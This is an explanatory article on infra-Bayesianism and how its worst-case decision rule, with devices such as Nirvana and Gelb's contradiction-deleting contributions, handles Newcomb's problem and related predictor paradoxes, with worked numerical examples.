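# Infra-Bayesian decision rules on Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and related paradoxes

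## The claim and its background

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of decision and learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020. In standard Bayesian theory, an agent describes its uncertainty with a single probability distribution and picks the option with the highest expected utility. An infra-Bayesian agent uses sets of distributions and picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set. Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the theory for agents that must learn about a world too complicated for them to describe. She also claims that it settles a family of decision-theory puzzles in which someone has predicted what the agent will do.

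Vanessa Kosoy made the claim most boldly in March 2021, in an interview with Daniel Filan for AXRP, his podcast on AI safety research. She said that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes", and named Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging as examples. A few sentences later she narrowed this to "at least a very large class of those problems", and she went on to add three conditions. The problem must be what she calls pseudocausal, which means roughly that the agent's fate must not depend on what it would do in a situation that has probability zero. The agent must face the problem repeatedly, and its initial hypotheses must include a suitable one. Under those conditions, she said, the agent's payoff converges to that of the best plan available from the outset. When Filan raised a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, she agreed that it was an exception and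 described the known repairs for it as "a little hacky". In a later interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she made the milder claim that the theory yields behaviour "more or less equivalent" to that of functional decision theory, one of the positions described below.

### Problems with a predictor

In a predictor problem, unlike an ordinary decision problem, what happens depends on what the agent would do as well as on what it does. A policy is a full plan that fixes the agent's action after every possible series of observations. A problem is policy-dependent if what happens depends on the agent's policy, including parts the agent never gets to carry out, and not only on the actions the agent takes.

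In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent a large prize, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

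Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) defines Newcombian problems exactly. An ordinary environment is a function that takes the history of actions and observations, up to and including the latest action, and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. A Newcombian problem consists of a function ν, which takes a policy π and the observations so far and returns such a distribution, and a loss for each complete course of events. Together, π and ν determine a distribution over complete courses of events, and the optimal policy is the one with the lowest expected loss under its own distribution.

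These cases do not require perfect prediction. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that a program already faces such a case if its programmers can guess its choices with 90 per cent accuracy. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give more everyday examples, such as a self-driving car whose driving style other drivers have learned to anticipate.

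### Four decision theories

Decision theorists disagree about what an agent should compare when it chooses between options. The disagreement shows up in a case that Soares and Fallenstein use, in which two identical deterministic programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an action only by what it causes. In the version built on Judea Pearl's causal graphs, the agent's action is a node. The agent cuts the arrows that lead into that node, sets the node to each available action in turn, and works out the effects. The agent's action does not cause the twin's move, so the agent holds that move fixed. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Defecting is worth more for every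 value of p, so both programs defect and each gets 1. Soares and Fallenstein reject CDT but acknowledge that it is the academic standard. They count David Lewis and James Joyce among the philosophers who hold that defecting against a perfect copy is rational.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent treats its own action as news and evaluates each action by the utility it should expect given that it takes that action. Richard Jeffrey set out this account of preference in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. In his later chapter *Decision*, he acknowledges that Newcomb problems pose a difficulty for it, because in them the agent sees its acts as "mere symptoms" of conditions it would like to bring about or prevent. The evidential agent does well in the twin case, where it expects its twin to act as it does and so expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. In other cases it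 can pay for good news that its payment did nothing to produce, which Lewis called an irrational policy of managing the news. EDT also has a formal difficulty, because the expected utility conditional on an action is undefined if the agent is certain that it will not take that action.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent ranks whole policies by how good they looked before any observation, then does what the best policy prescribes for the observation it has made. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with blackmail. A researcher can release a virus that will cost an automated trader $150 million unless the trader pays $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the trader will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so a causal agent pays. But refusing is the better policy, because the researcher never releases the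 virus against a trader whose policy is to refuse. They argue more generally that an agent that chooses policies can always adopt the policy of responding step by step to its observations, while a step-by-step agent cannot always imitate the best policy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of Dai's theory. An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, counting the effects everywhere that procedure runs. In the twin case, the same procedure determines both moves, so the twins get either 2 each or 1 each, and the agent cooperates. Dai's theory already combined this idea with choosing policies, and it needs both. An agent that chooses policies but still reasons causally will pay a blackmailer who bases his prediction on a copy of its original source code, because nothing the agent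 does now can causally affect that copy. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy used the names UDT and FDT almost interchangeably.

The idea that UDT and FDT share also lacked an adequate mathematical formulation. If a deterministic program returns "cooperate", it could not have returned anything else, so asking what would have followed had it returned "defect" means asking about the consequences of a mathematical falsehood. Conditional probability does not help, because the event has probability zero, and Pearl's method only explains how to cut causal arrows. Soares and Fallenstein sketched a graph with logical arrows next to the causal ones, but they conceded that it was unclear how to encode logical relations in a graph or how a change should spread along them. They wrote that there was "no fully satisfactory formalization" of such counterfactuals. Seven years later, Kosoy said much the same of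 UDT as a whole.

Infra-Bayesianism does not fill this gap, which matters for judging Kosoy's claim. The agent never works out what would follow if its own algorithm had a different output. It compares policies against a set of environments, each of which responds only to actions, and Kosoy contends that this is enough for most of the puzzles.

### Sets of distributions and the worst case

Sometimes an agent has no good grounds for any particular probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and the field of imprecise probability represents it with a set of distributions, usually a closed and convex one (a credal set). Aryal and colleagues trace the approach to Isaac Levi (1980) and Peter Walley (1991). For an event that either happens or does not, a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45, the example Kosoy gives in the AXRP interview.

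Suppose this is an agent's interval for the probability p of rain tomorrow, and someone offers to buy or sell, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Buying the ticket gains p − 0.40 on average, which at worst (p = 0.30) is a loss of 10 cents. Selling it gains 0.40 − p, which at worst (p = 0.45) is a loss of 5 cents. Declining gains nothing, whatever p is, so an agent that goes by the worst case declines. A Bayesian who averaged over the interval to get 0.375 would sell and expect to make 2.5 cents. The worst-case agent gives up that expected profit in exchange for a guarantee that it won't lose money on average, wherever in the interval p lies.

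The infra-Bayesian rule applies the same reasoning to policies. If E is the set of environments that a hypothesis allows, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = min over μ in E of the expected utility of π in μ,

and the agent chooses the policy for which V is highest. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), the post in which Appel and Kosoy launched the theory under their forum names, attribute the choice of μ to an imaginary adversary called Murphy. Murphy looks at the agent's policy first and picks the environment afterwards. This ordering does a great deal of work in the predictor problems: each single environment in the set reacts only to actions, but Murphy's choice among them depends on the policy.

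Such an agent can hold many hypotheses at once, each with its own set of environments, and weight them with ordinary prior probabilities. The value of a policy is the weighted average of its worst cases, one for each hypothesis. Murphy can choose the worst environment within each hypothesis but can't change the weights, so the agent is less pessimistic than it may sound. The full theory also attaches a scale factor and a constant term to each distribution, so that the agent can update on what it sees without abandoning its original policy.

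Kosoy acknowledges that much of this has a long history. She told Filan in 2022 that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described an equivalent update rule in different mathematical terms. She and Appel claim as new their mathematical form of the rule, the connection with reinforcement learning theory (the study of agents that learn by acting and collecting rewards), and the application to Newcomb's problem and related problems.

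### Why the authors wanted it

The main motive for infra-Bayesianism was a limitation of Bayesian learning, rather than the problem of predictors. The guarantees of Bayesian learning mostly depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses to which the agent gives some probability. Diffractor and Vanessa argue that this assumption never holds for a general agent in the real world. The agent's environment is the whole world, which contains the agent itself and possibly more complex agents, and an agent cannot use hypotheses that require more computation than it has.

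When a Bayesian agent has no hypothesis that fits part of its environment, it can also fail to learn the parts that follow simple rules. Kosoy's example is an endless string of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a simple rule and the odd-numbered bits follow something too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses. She told Filan in 2022 that the agent's failure on the odd bits can stop it from converging to the truth about the even ones, because each hypothesis has to make definite predictions about all the bits and is judged on all of them. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold the hypothesis "every even bit is zero", which is the set of all distributions that make the even bits zero and leaves the odd bits unspecified. If the world satisfies that hypothesis, the agent is guaranteed at least the worst-case value, whatever the odd bits are.

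The founding post sets three requirements for the theory. Updating on evidence should not lead the agent to depart from its earlier plan. Hypotheses that do not differ in any way that matters should count as one. The framework should also accommodate the problems that motivated UDT, a decision-theoretic use that Kosoy regards as a special case of the larger project. An agent cannot simulate a predictor that can simulate it, because it would then have a complete model of itself. None of the agent's exact hypotheses can therefore describe a world with such a predictor.

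A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022), an explanatory post, asked why Bayesianism shouldn't be combined with UDT if it does badly on these puzzles when combined with causal decision theory. The reply mainly cited realizability. That answer is reasonable, but it weakens the 2021 claim because the puzzles alone do not show that anyone needs infra-Bayesianism. A Bayesian who already knows how outcomes depend on policies can rank the policies and pick the best. The case for the theory has to rest on agents that lack this knowledge and must work with the hypotheses they can hold.

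### What would count as a solution

Whether infra-Bayesianism "solves" Newcomb's problem therefore depends on how strict the standard for a solution is. The weakest standard requires only that the rule give the right answer when the agent is given the right model. The right answer here is the updateless one, the policy with the highest expected utility on the assumption that the predictor predicts correctly. Meeting this standard may take little, because under Gelb's definition the best policy follows by arithmetic once a modeller has written down ν. An infra-Bayesian agent could still fail, since a worst-case rule might rank the policies differently, and in one version of the transparent-box problem it does.

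It is harder to represent Newcomb's problem without presupposing the answer. A table in which one-boxers find a million dollars and two-boxers find the opaque box empty already settles the question for anyone who chooses by policy. Kosoy does not use such a table. In reinforcement learning, a hypothesis specifies what the agent will observe after each series of actions, and she told Filan in 2021 that "it's going to predict what I will do" is not a legitimate hypothesis of that type. Her agent starts with Knightian uncertainty about the prediction. A further device, called Nirvana, gives maximal reward to any action that contradicts the prediction, so a wrong prediction is never the worst case. It is fair to suspect that this device also presupposes the answer, and whether it does depends on the details of the construction.

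It is harder still for an agent to learn the answer from experience. This is closest to what Kosoy means by solving a problem, which is that the agent can build a model of it that leads to the actions with the most utility. She thinks the natural setting for studying this is repeated play, where one can ask which model and behaviour the agent converges to. For Newcomb's problem, Gelb states that if the model is in the agent's hypothesis space, the agent must converge to taking one box in order to achieve low regret, that is, to fall little short of what the best policy would have achieved. This condition is substantial, and it leaves open where the hypothesis comes from and how likely a learner is to have it.

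All of this assumes that the updateless answers are correct, and many philosophers do not. A causal decision theorist can accept every theorem about infra-Bayesian agents and still hold that once the boxes are full, an agent that takes both is $1,000 better off than if it had taken only one. Soares and Fallenstein argue for the updateless answer on the grounds that agents who choose by policy end up with more. Defenders of causal theory have an old reply, which Kosoy mentions in the AXRP interview, that someone can devise a problem on which any given kind of agent does badly, so a poor result proves little until the parties agree on which problems are fair. Yudkowsky proposed that a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent chooses and not on the algorithm it used to choose, a test that Newcomb's problem passes. Kosoy suggests pseudocausality as a fairness condition of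 her own, though she told Filan she was not sure it was good enough.

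## How the infra-Bayesian rule represents a predictor

Predictors are hard to describe under Kosoy's standard for a legitimate hypothesis. An ordinary environment responds only to actions already taken, so it must treat two policies alike if they have produced the same actions so far, even if they would choose different actions tomorrow or in a branch the agent never enters. A predictor can distinguish such policies, so Gelb's function ν takes the whole policy as input. No single environment can reproduce ν if the next observation depends on something about the policy that the agent's actions have not yet revealed.

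A set of environments can represent a predictor even if none of its members can do so alone, because Murphy sees the agent's policy before choosing among them. Diffractor and Vanessa's "Nirvana trick" constructs the set so that Murphy's choice imitates the predictor.

### Building the set

For each policy σ the agent could have, the modeller uses ν to make an environment e(σ) with σ hard-coded. This environment draws every observation from ν as if the agent's policy were σ, whatever the agent's policy really is. Wrong predictions are therefore possible, since an agent with a different policy π may be in e(σ).

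The modeller then adds a rule to each environment e(σ) that sends the agent permanently to Nirvana, a state of maximal reward, as soon as it takes an action other than the one σ prescribes at that point. Applying this rule requires only the history and the latest action, so e(σ) is still an ordinary environment. The agent's hypothesis is the set of all these environments, with Knightian uncertainty about which one is real.

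To illustrate the rule, suppose the agent has two possible policies, A and B, that utilities run from 0 to 1, and that a wrong prediction is always revealed.

| Agent's policy | Utility if the prediction is A | Utility if the prediction is B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without Nirvana | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, without Nirvana | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A, with Nirvana | 0.6 | Nirvana | 0.6 |
| B, with Nirvana | Nirvana | 0.3 | 0.3 |

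If the predictor is right, A yields 0.6 and B yields 0.3, so the updateless answer is A. Without Nirvana, the worst-case rule picks B, because Murphy responds to A with a wrong prediction, which leaves the agent with 0.1. With Nirvana, a wrong prediction gives the agent the best possible outcome, so Murphy minimizes the agent's utility by correctly predicting its policy. The worst case of each policy is then its utility under a correct prediction, and the agent picks A. The utilities under a wrong prediction, 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B, no longer affect the choice.

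Murphy chooses the environment that minimises the agent's utility. Because a wrong prediction would give the agent the Nirvana reward, this is the environment that predicts the agent's policy correctly. This works only if the set contains an environment for every policy. If the modeller left out e(A), policy A would lead to Nirvana in every remaining environment, and the agent would choose A for a reward that no real predictor would give. Appel and Kosoy therefore require that Murphy can choose an environment without Nirvana, whatever the agent's policy.

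The construction also covers fallible predictors. If ν describes a predictor that errs one time in ten, each e(σ) includes that error rate. The agent goes to Nirvana only if its action differs from the hard-coded policy's, so a mistake by the predictor does not send it there. Murphy "predicts correctly" by putting the agent's own policy into ν, and the problem specifies how ν uses that policy.

### Infinite and bounded Nirvana

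The example assumed that the agent's actions always reveal a wrong prediction. Often they do so only with some probability, because the agent's policy may differ from the predicted one only in a situation that the agent might not reach. The value assigned to Nirvana then matters.

In the first version, which Appel and Kosoy developed in 2020, Nirvana counts as infinite reward. Any positive chance of exposing a wrong prediction then gives the agent infinite expected utility, so Murphy always avoids it. If the chance is zero, the infinite reward has no effect, but Kosoy's pseudocausality condition excludes such cases.

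The infinite version complicates the mathematics. The full theory uses measures that can be negative in places, and a negative weight on Nirvana would have a value of minus infinity, which a worst-case agent could not ignore. The theory therefore has to forbid such weights, which means adjusting many of its definitions. To average several of these hypotheses into a prior, a modeller has to remove Nirvana, take the average and then put Nirvana back. Infinite Nirvana also requires deterministic policies, because an agent that tossed a coin between A and B would have some chance of contradicting either prediction and so would expect infinite reward in both environments.

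In the bounded version, an agent that contradicts the prediction receives the best ordinary reward from then on. This keeps every utility on the same finite scale, which suits learning theory. But bounded Nirvana deters Murphy only if the agent has a good enough chance of getting there. Suppose the agent plays π and Murphy considers the wrong prediction σ. Let

- v be the agent's expected utility if the prediction is right,
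- q be the probability that, under the prediction σ, the agent takes an action that contradicts it,
- w be the agent's average utility in the branches where no contradiction occurs.

If Nirvana is worth 1, the wrong prediction gives the agent q + (1 − q)w. Murphy has nothing to gain from it when

q + (1 − q)w ≥ v,

or, if w is below 1, when q ≥ (v − w)/(1 − w).

In the example, an agent that plays A has v = 0.6, and w = 0.1 if Murphy predicts B. Murphy no longer benefits from predicting wrongly once q reaches 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. At q = 0.5, Murphy mispredicts and the worst case of A falls to 0.55, but the agent still chooses A because B is worth only 0.3. The agent switches to B only when q falls below about 0.22. At q = 0.2, for instance, A is worth 0.28. Bounded Nirvana can therefore misstate the value of a policy and still lead to the right decision, but when q is too low the decision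 is wrong as well.

Delay also weakens the deterrent. Suppose the agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.99 and the total weight of all steps is 1. A Nirvana that begins after 100 steps is then worth only 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. If the prediction affects the agent now and the agent can refute it only much later, Murphy may choose a wrong prediction. A more patient agent is less vulnerable to this.

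Appel later worked out how much exposure is enough in general. Suppose that ordinary utilities lie between 0 and some number x, while Nirvana is worth 1. Take the distribution over outcomes that follows from the wrong prediction and the one that follows from the right prediction, and let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. Murphy gains nothing from mispredicting, whatever the utilities within that range, exactly when

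q ≥ x · d.

A prediction may have large effects only if the agent has a good chance of proving it wrong. Appel gives an example that violates this condition. An agent has died, and the Egyptian god Anubis will either admit it to the afterlife or have it devoured, based solely on what the agent would do in a very improbable situation in the afterlife. If that situation has a probability of 1 in 100, the prospect of Nirvana adds at most 0.01 to the agent's expected utility, while a wrong judgement may deprive it of nearly everything.

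Given the inequality, shrinking ordinary utilities relative to Nirvana could remedy this by making x small. If nothing in the agent's existence is worth more than 0.01, it loses at most 0.01 by being devoured, and the small chance of Nirvana compensates for the loss. But the more Nirvana is worth compared with everything else, the more strongly the agent is drawn to any action that is improbable under its hypotheses, because taking that action would prove them wrong.

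### Gelb's version: contradictions that delete probability

Gelb's formulation of 2025 needs no Nirvana state. The state of the world in her models has two parts, a predicted policy and the observations made so far in the current episode. The agent sees only the latest observation and never the predicted policy. At the start of an episode every predicted policy is possible, as is every probabilistic mixture of them, and Murphy chooses. What happens next depends on the agent's action:

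- If the action agrees with the predicted policy, the model draws the next observation from ν and adds it to the state.
- If the action contradicts the predicted policy, the branch ends and its probability disappears.
- If the episode is over, the model starts a new one, and Murphy may choose a new prediction.

Once probability can disappear, the remaining probabilities need not add up to 1, so Gelb replaces probability distributions with contributions. A contribution θ on a set X of outcomes gives each outcome a weight of zero or more, and the total weight θ(X) is at most 1. She interprets the missing weight, 1 − θ(X), as the probability of a logical contradiction. If L(x) is the loss in outcome x, on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected loss under θ is the sum of θ(x)L(x) over all outcomes. A hypothesis gives each policy a set of contributions, and the policy's expected loss is the largest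 expected loss in that set. The agent chooses the policy with the smallest maximum.

Gelb requires these sets to be closed and convex, and to contain every contribution smaller than one already in the set. This last requirement never changes a decision, because adding smaller contributions cannot raise the maximum loss. It explains the word "fuzzy" in her title, since a distribution can belong to such a set to a degree, while an ordinary credal set either contains it or does not. The degree is the largest fraction p for which p times the distribution is in the set.

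Deleting probability has the same effect as bounded Nirvana. Write utility as U = 1 − L. Then for any contribution θ,

1 − (expected loss under θ) = (sum of θ(x)U(x) over all outcomes) + (1 − θ(X)).

The right-hand side is the expected utility of an agent that receives utility 1 whenever its action contradicts the prediction. Maximizing loss, as Murphy does, is therefore equivalent to minimizing utility with bounded Nirvana. In the example with q = 0.5, when the agent plays A against the prediction B, half of the probability is removed and the other half carries a loss of 0.9. The expected loss is 0.45, which corresponds to the utility of 0.55 calculated above. Murphy prefers this to the correct prediction, under which the loss is 0.4.

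The match is exact if a contradiction gives the whole course of events utility 1. It is looser if Nirvana gives the best reward only from that moment on, because deleting a branch also removes the agent's earlier losses. This makes no difference in a single short decision with no earlier losses, but it can matter over many rounds. In 2021 Appel listed the connection between "1 utility" and "1 reward from then on" as unfinished work.

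### Belief functions

A belief function can also be used in place of a set of environments. It takes a policy and returns the set of weighted outcome distributions that could result from it, each with an offset, the constant term that the theory uses in updating. The value of the policy is the lowest expected utility in that set, including the offset. Any set of environments yields a belief function, which can be constructed by letting the policy interact with each environment and collecting the results.

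Diffractor and Vanessa regard belief functions as more fundamental than sets of environments, because sets of environments can differ in ways that don't matter for any policy. Suppose the agent takes action 0 or 1 and then observes 0 or 1. One set contains an environment that always shows 0 and another that always shows 1. A second set also includes an environment that copies the agent's action. If the agent plays 0, the copying environment gives the same result as the one that always shows 0. If the agent plays 1, it gives the same result as the one that always shows 1. The copying environment therefore gives Murphy no new option against either policy, so the two sets have the same belief function.

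Belief functions can also replace Nirvana. With infinite Nirvana, Murphy never chooses a distribution that gives the agent any chance of reaching it, so the modeller can delete all such distributions without changing the value of any policy. In the original example, this leaves one outcome for each action, worth 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. In the bounded version, Murphy may sometimes accept a chance of Nirvana, so the modeller removes the Nirvana branches and adds their probability to the offset. Appel and Kosoy proved that, for pseudocausal problems, one can also start from the belief function, put Nirvana back and recover a set of environments.

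A modeller could skip the environments and write down the distribution that ν assigns to each policy. This table is a valid belief function and represents ν exactly, but it settles the predictor problem in advance because it leaves Murphy no choice to make. The formalism is simpler without environments, but the modeller can no longer claim that an agent can represent a predictor using only hypotheses about how the world responds to actions.

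### Whether Nirvana is an ad hoc device

Critics have objected that no predictor problem contains a state of infinite bliss. They argue that the modeller adds this outcome, sets its value so that Murphy will avoid it, and then presents the result as a discovery about rational choice. Diffractor and Vanessa introduced the outcome as a trick. In a later review of that introduction, Appel conceded that the trick had looked like a "weird hack that happens to work", but wrote that it now "pops straight out when you make all the math as elegant as possible".

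Appel's derivation starts from a hypothesis about complete courses of events, which include the agent's own actions. The hypothesis doesn't take an action as an input, so the only way to work out what follows from a policy is to restrict the hypothesis to the courses of events that the policy could produce. In infra-Bayesian theory, this restriction also requires assigning a value to the excluded courses of events. The simplest choices are 0 and 1.

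Suppose a hypothesis contains two distributions, which give the event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the agent's utility is 0.5 if the event occurs. If excluded outcomes are worth 0, the distributions have values of 0.1 and 0.4. Murphy picks the first, so the agent uses the distribution that gave the event the lower probability. If excluded outcomes are worth 1, the values are 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Murphy picks the second, so the agent uses the distribution that gave the event the higher probability. Appel argues that only the second behaviour makes sense.

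If excluded outcomes are worth 1, the example of policies A and B needs no special state. The hypothesis contains two possible courses of events, one in which the agent plays A and gets 0.6 and one in which it plays B and gets 0.3. Restricting to A leaves the first at 0.6 and raises the value of the second to 1, so A is worth 0.6, the worst case. B is worth 0.3 by the same reasoning. The Nirvana rule gave the same values.

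Both sizes of Nirvana follow from the same reasoning. If a restriction rules out everything, Murphy has nothing to choose from, and by the usual convention the minimum over an empty set is the top of the scale. That is 1 if utilities run from 0 to 1, and infinity if they have no upper limit. Appel blames much of the ugliness of the 2020 treatment on trying to combine infinite reward with mathematics built for the scale from 0 to 1. Modal decision theory, an older proposal, has a similar feature. Its agent searches for proofs about the consequences of its actions, and if it can prove that it won't take some action, it can also prove that taking it would lead to the best possible outcome.

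This is a good answer to the complaint that the size of the reward is arbitrary, but the derivation still depends on a choice about what the agent cares about. When an infra-Bayesian agent updates on an observation, it values the excluded branches at what they are actually worth to it, but when it restricts a hypothesis to its own policy, it values the excluded branches at 1. Appel's reason is that an agent that has decided on a policy no longer cares what would have happened under a different one. This is a plausible premise about decisions, but elegance alone does not establish it.

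Another part of the criticism still holds, which is that the construction returns what the modeller put in. Every e(σ) already specifies how ν treats an agent with policy σ, so Nirvana adds no information about how a predictor would respond to a policy. The construction only turns what the modeller specified into a hypothesis about actions and observations, which an agent can hold alongside other hypotheses and test against experience.

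### Optimism with a penalty

The derivation assumes the worst-case rule, and a reader of Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction asked whether the trick would break under any other rule. Appel replied that it also works in reverse, with an agent that judges each policy by its best case and an infinitely bad outcome for contradicting the prediction. The best case for each policy is then a correct prediction, worth 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, so the agent chooses A, as before. The penalty would not work with the worst-case rule, because Murphy would mispredict every policy, making them all worth minus infinity and giving the agent no reason to prefer one to another.

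Kosoy agreed that optimism with a penalty gives the same behaviour in Newcomb's problem. She prefers the worst case because it guarantees a minimum utility. A sufficiently patient agent gets almost that much or more whenever the true environment satisfies one of the hypotheses in a class it can learn. Best-case reasoning gives no such guarantee, because the best case is an upper limit and the actual utility may be far lower.

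The difference shows up in the earlier bet on rain. An optimist sells the 40-cent ticket because selling could gain up to 10 cents on average, while buying could gain only up to 5. If the true probability is 0.45, the top of the agent's interval, the optimist loses an average of 5 cents per ticket even though its hypothesis was correct. The worst-case agent declines the bet and loses nothing. Predictor problems alone therefore give no reason to prefer pessimism to optimism. Kosoy's argument for pessimism depends on the parts of the world that the agent cannot predict.

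## Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the simplest test of the infra-Bayesian construction, because the agent makes one choice and observes nothing beforehand. The agent takes either an opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000 (two-boxing). A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left it empty otherwise. The agent knows these rules and knows that the predictor is rarely or never wrong, but cannot change the boxes' contents.

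| | Opaque box full (predictor expected one-boxing) | Opaque box empty (predictor expected two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The case for each choice

The dominance argument for two-boxing compares the entries within each column. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent doesn't need to know which column it is in. If m is the agent's probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000m dollars and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000m + 1,000 dollars, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every m.

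The expected-value argument for one-boxing lets m depend on the choice. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. One-boxing then has an expected return of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while two-boxing has an expected return of 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. The predictor doesn't have to be anywhere near this good. With accuracy r, one-boxing has the higher expected return whenever

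1,000,000r > 1,001,000(1 − r) + 1,000r,

which is true for any r above 0.5005.

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, traces the dispute to what each side expects from taking both boxes. The one-boxer expects only the small prize, while the two-boxer expects the small prize plus whatever one-boxing would have brought. Hoang studies a predictor that has all the agent's information and more, calculates a probability that the agent will one-box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. One-boxing then has the higher expected reward only if choosing it raises the agent's probability of a full box by more than 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001. Hoang proves that an agent should take both boxes if it believes the predictor knows no more about its decision than the agent does, and one box if it believes the predictor is close to omniscient. The theorem explains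 when the agent's choice is good evidence about the box, but a two-boxer can accept it and still deny that an agent should choose an act for its value as evidence.

### Gelb's calculation

The agent sees nothing before it chooses, so it has two deterministic policies, and the predictor predicts which one it follows. Gelb sets the loss at 0 for $1 million and 1 for $1,000.

| Agent's policy | Murphy predicts one-boxing | Murphy predicts two-boxing | Largest loss |
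|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000, loss 0 | Contradiction, loss 0 | 0 |
| Two-box | Contradiction, loss 0 | $1,000, loss 1 | 1 |

The two contradicted branches lose all their probability once the agent has acted, so they add nothing to the expected loss. Murphy cannot increase the loss by mixing the predictions. If Murphy predicts one-boxing with probability s, a two-boxer's expected loss is 1 − s, which is highest at s = 0. The worst-case loss is therefore 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so the agent takes one box.

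On this scale, Murphy is indifferent between the two predictions when the agent one-boxes, because both give a loss of 0. This tie arises only because $1 million is treated as the best possible result. If the loss instead runs from 0 for $1,001,000 to 1 for nothing, $1 million has a loss of about 0.001 and $1,000 a loss of about 0.999. Murphy then strictly prefers the correct prediction against either policy, and the agent still one-boxes. The earlier worries about bounded Nirvana do not arise here, because a wrong prediction is always about the act the agent goes on to perform, so the agent is certain to contradict it.

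Without the contradiction rule, the worst-case agent takes both boxes. Murphy leaves the opaque box empty whatever the agent's policy is, so one-boxing yields nothing and two-boxing yields $1,000. Adding the rule, which determines how wrong predictions are treated, makes the agent one-box.

Gelb observes that the finished model is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which one-boxing leads to a full box and two-boxing to an empty one. Any agent that maximises expected utility in that environment will one-box without using sets of distributions. In repeated play, a conventional reinforcement learner that only tracks the rewards each action has brought will also one-box, as Kosoy grants for the original problem. Gelb's calculation confirms that the infra-Bayesian rule gets Newcomb's problem right by the updateless standard, but much simpler methods do too.

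### A fallible predictor

Aryal and colleagues ran a version of the problem on a working infra-Bayesian agent. Their transparent box holds $1, and their opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The agent chooses a probability p of one-boxing. A predictor with accuracy a, anywhere from 0.5 to 1, reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability

p(2a − 1) + (1 − a).

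At a = 1 it predicts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent one-boxes, and at a = 0.5 it guesses at random.

The best policy follows from a short calculation. The agent always receives whatever is in the opaque box, and it receives an extra $1 whenever it takes both boxes. Its expected reward is therefore

10[p(2a − 1) + (1 − a)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10a + p(20a − 11).

Always one-boxing (p = 1) gives 10a, and always two-boxing (p = 0) gives 11 − 10a. One-boxing is better when 10a > 11 − 10a, which means a > 0.55. Randomising never beats the better pure choice, because the reward changes linearly with p. At a = 0.55, every value of p gives 5.5. This threshold is higher than the 0.5005 of the original problem because the large prize is only ten times the small one, instead of a thousand times.

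Aryal and colleagues averaged their simulations over 1,000 episodes and found that the agent chose the optimal policy throughout. It one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55 and two-boxed when it was below. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 1. With a random predictor, one-boxing earns 5 and two-boxing earns 6.

The agent learned none of this, because Aryal and colleagues gave it the whole reward table and the predictor's accuracy. They write that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". The agent doesn't revise its beliefs after an observation, and the 1,000 episodes only average out random variation.

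The worst-case rule seems not to have affected the result either. Aryal and colleagues describe no Knightian uncertainty in this experiment, and they point out that when a set has a single member, its worst case is an ordinary expected value. Their program also passes the agent's policy directly to the environment, so it doesn't need Nirvana or contradictions to make Murphy predict correctly. A Bayesian agent that ranked policies by the formula above would behave the same way. The experiment shows that the code evaluates policies correctly, but it doesn't test the infra-Bayesian way of representing a predictor.

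The rule would matter if the agent did not know the predictor's accuracy. Suppose it knows only that the accuracy is between 0.5 and 0.9. The worst-case expected reward is 5 for one-boxing, at an accuracy of 0.5, and 2 for two-boxing, at an accuracy of 0.9. An infra-Bayesian agent with this hypothesis would instead one-box with probability one half, because this gives an expected reward of 5.5 at any accuracy and no other policy guarantees as much. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the interval would one-box and expect a reward of 7.

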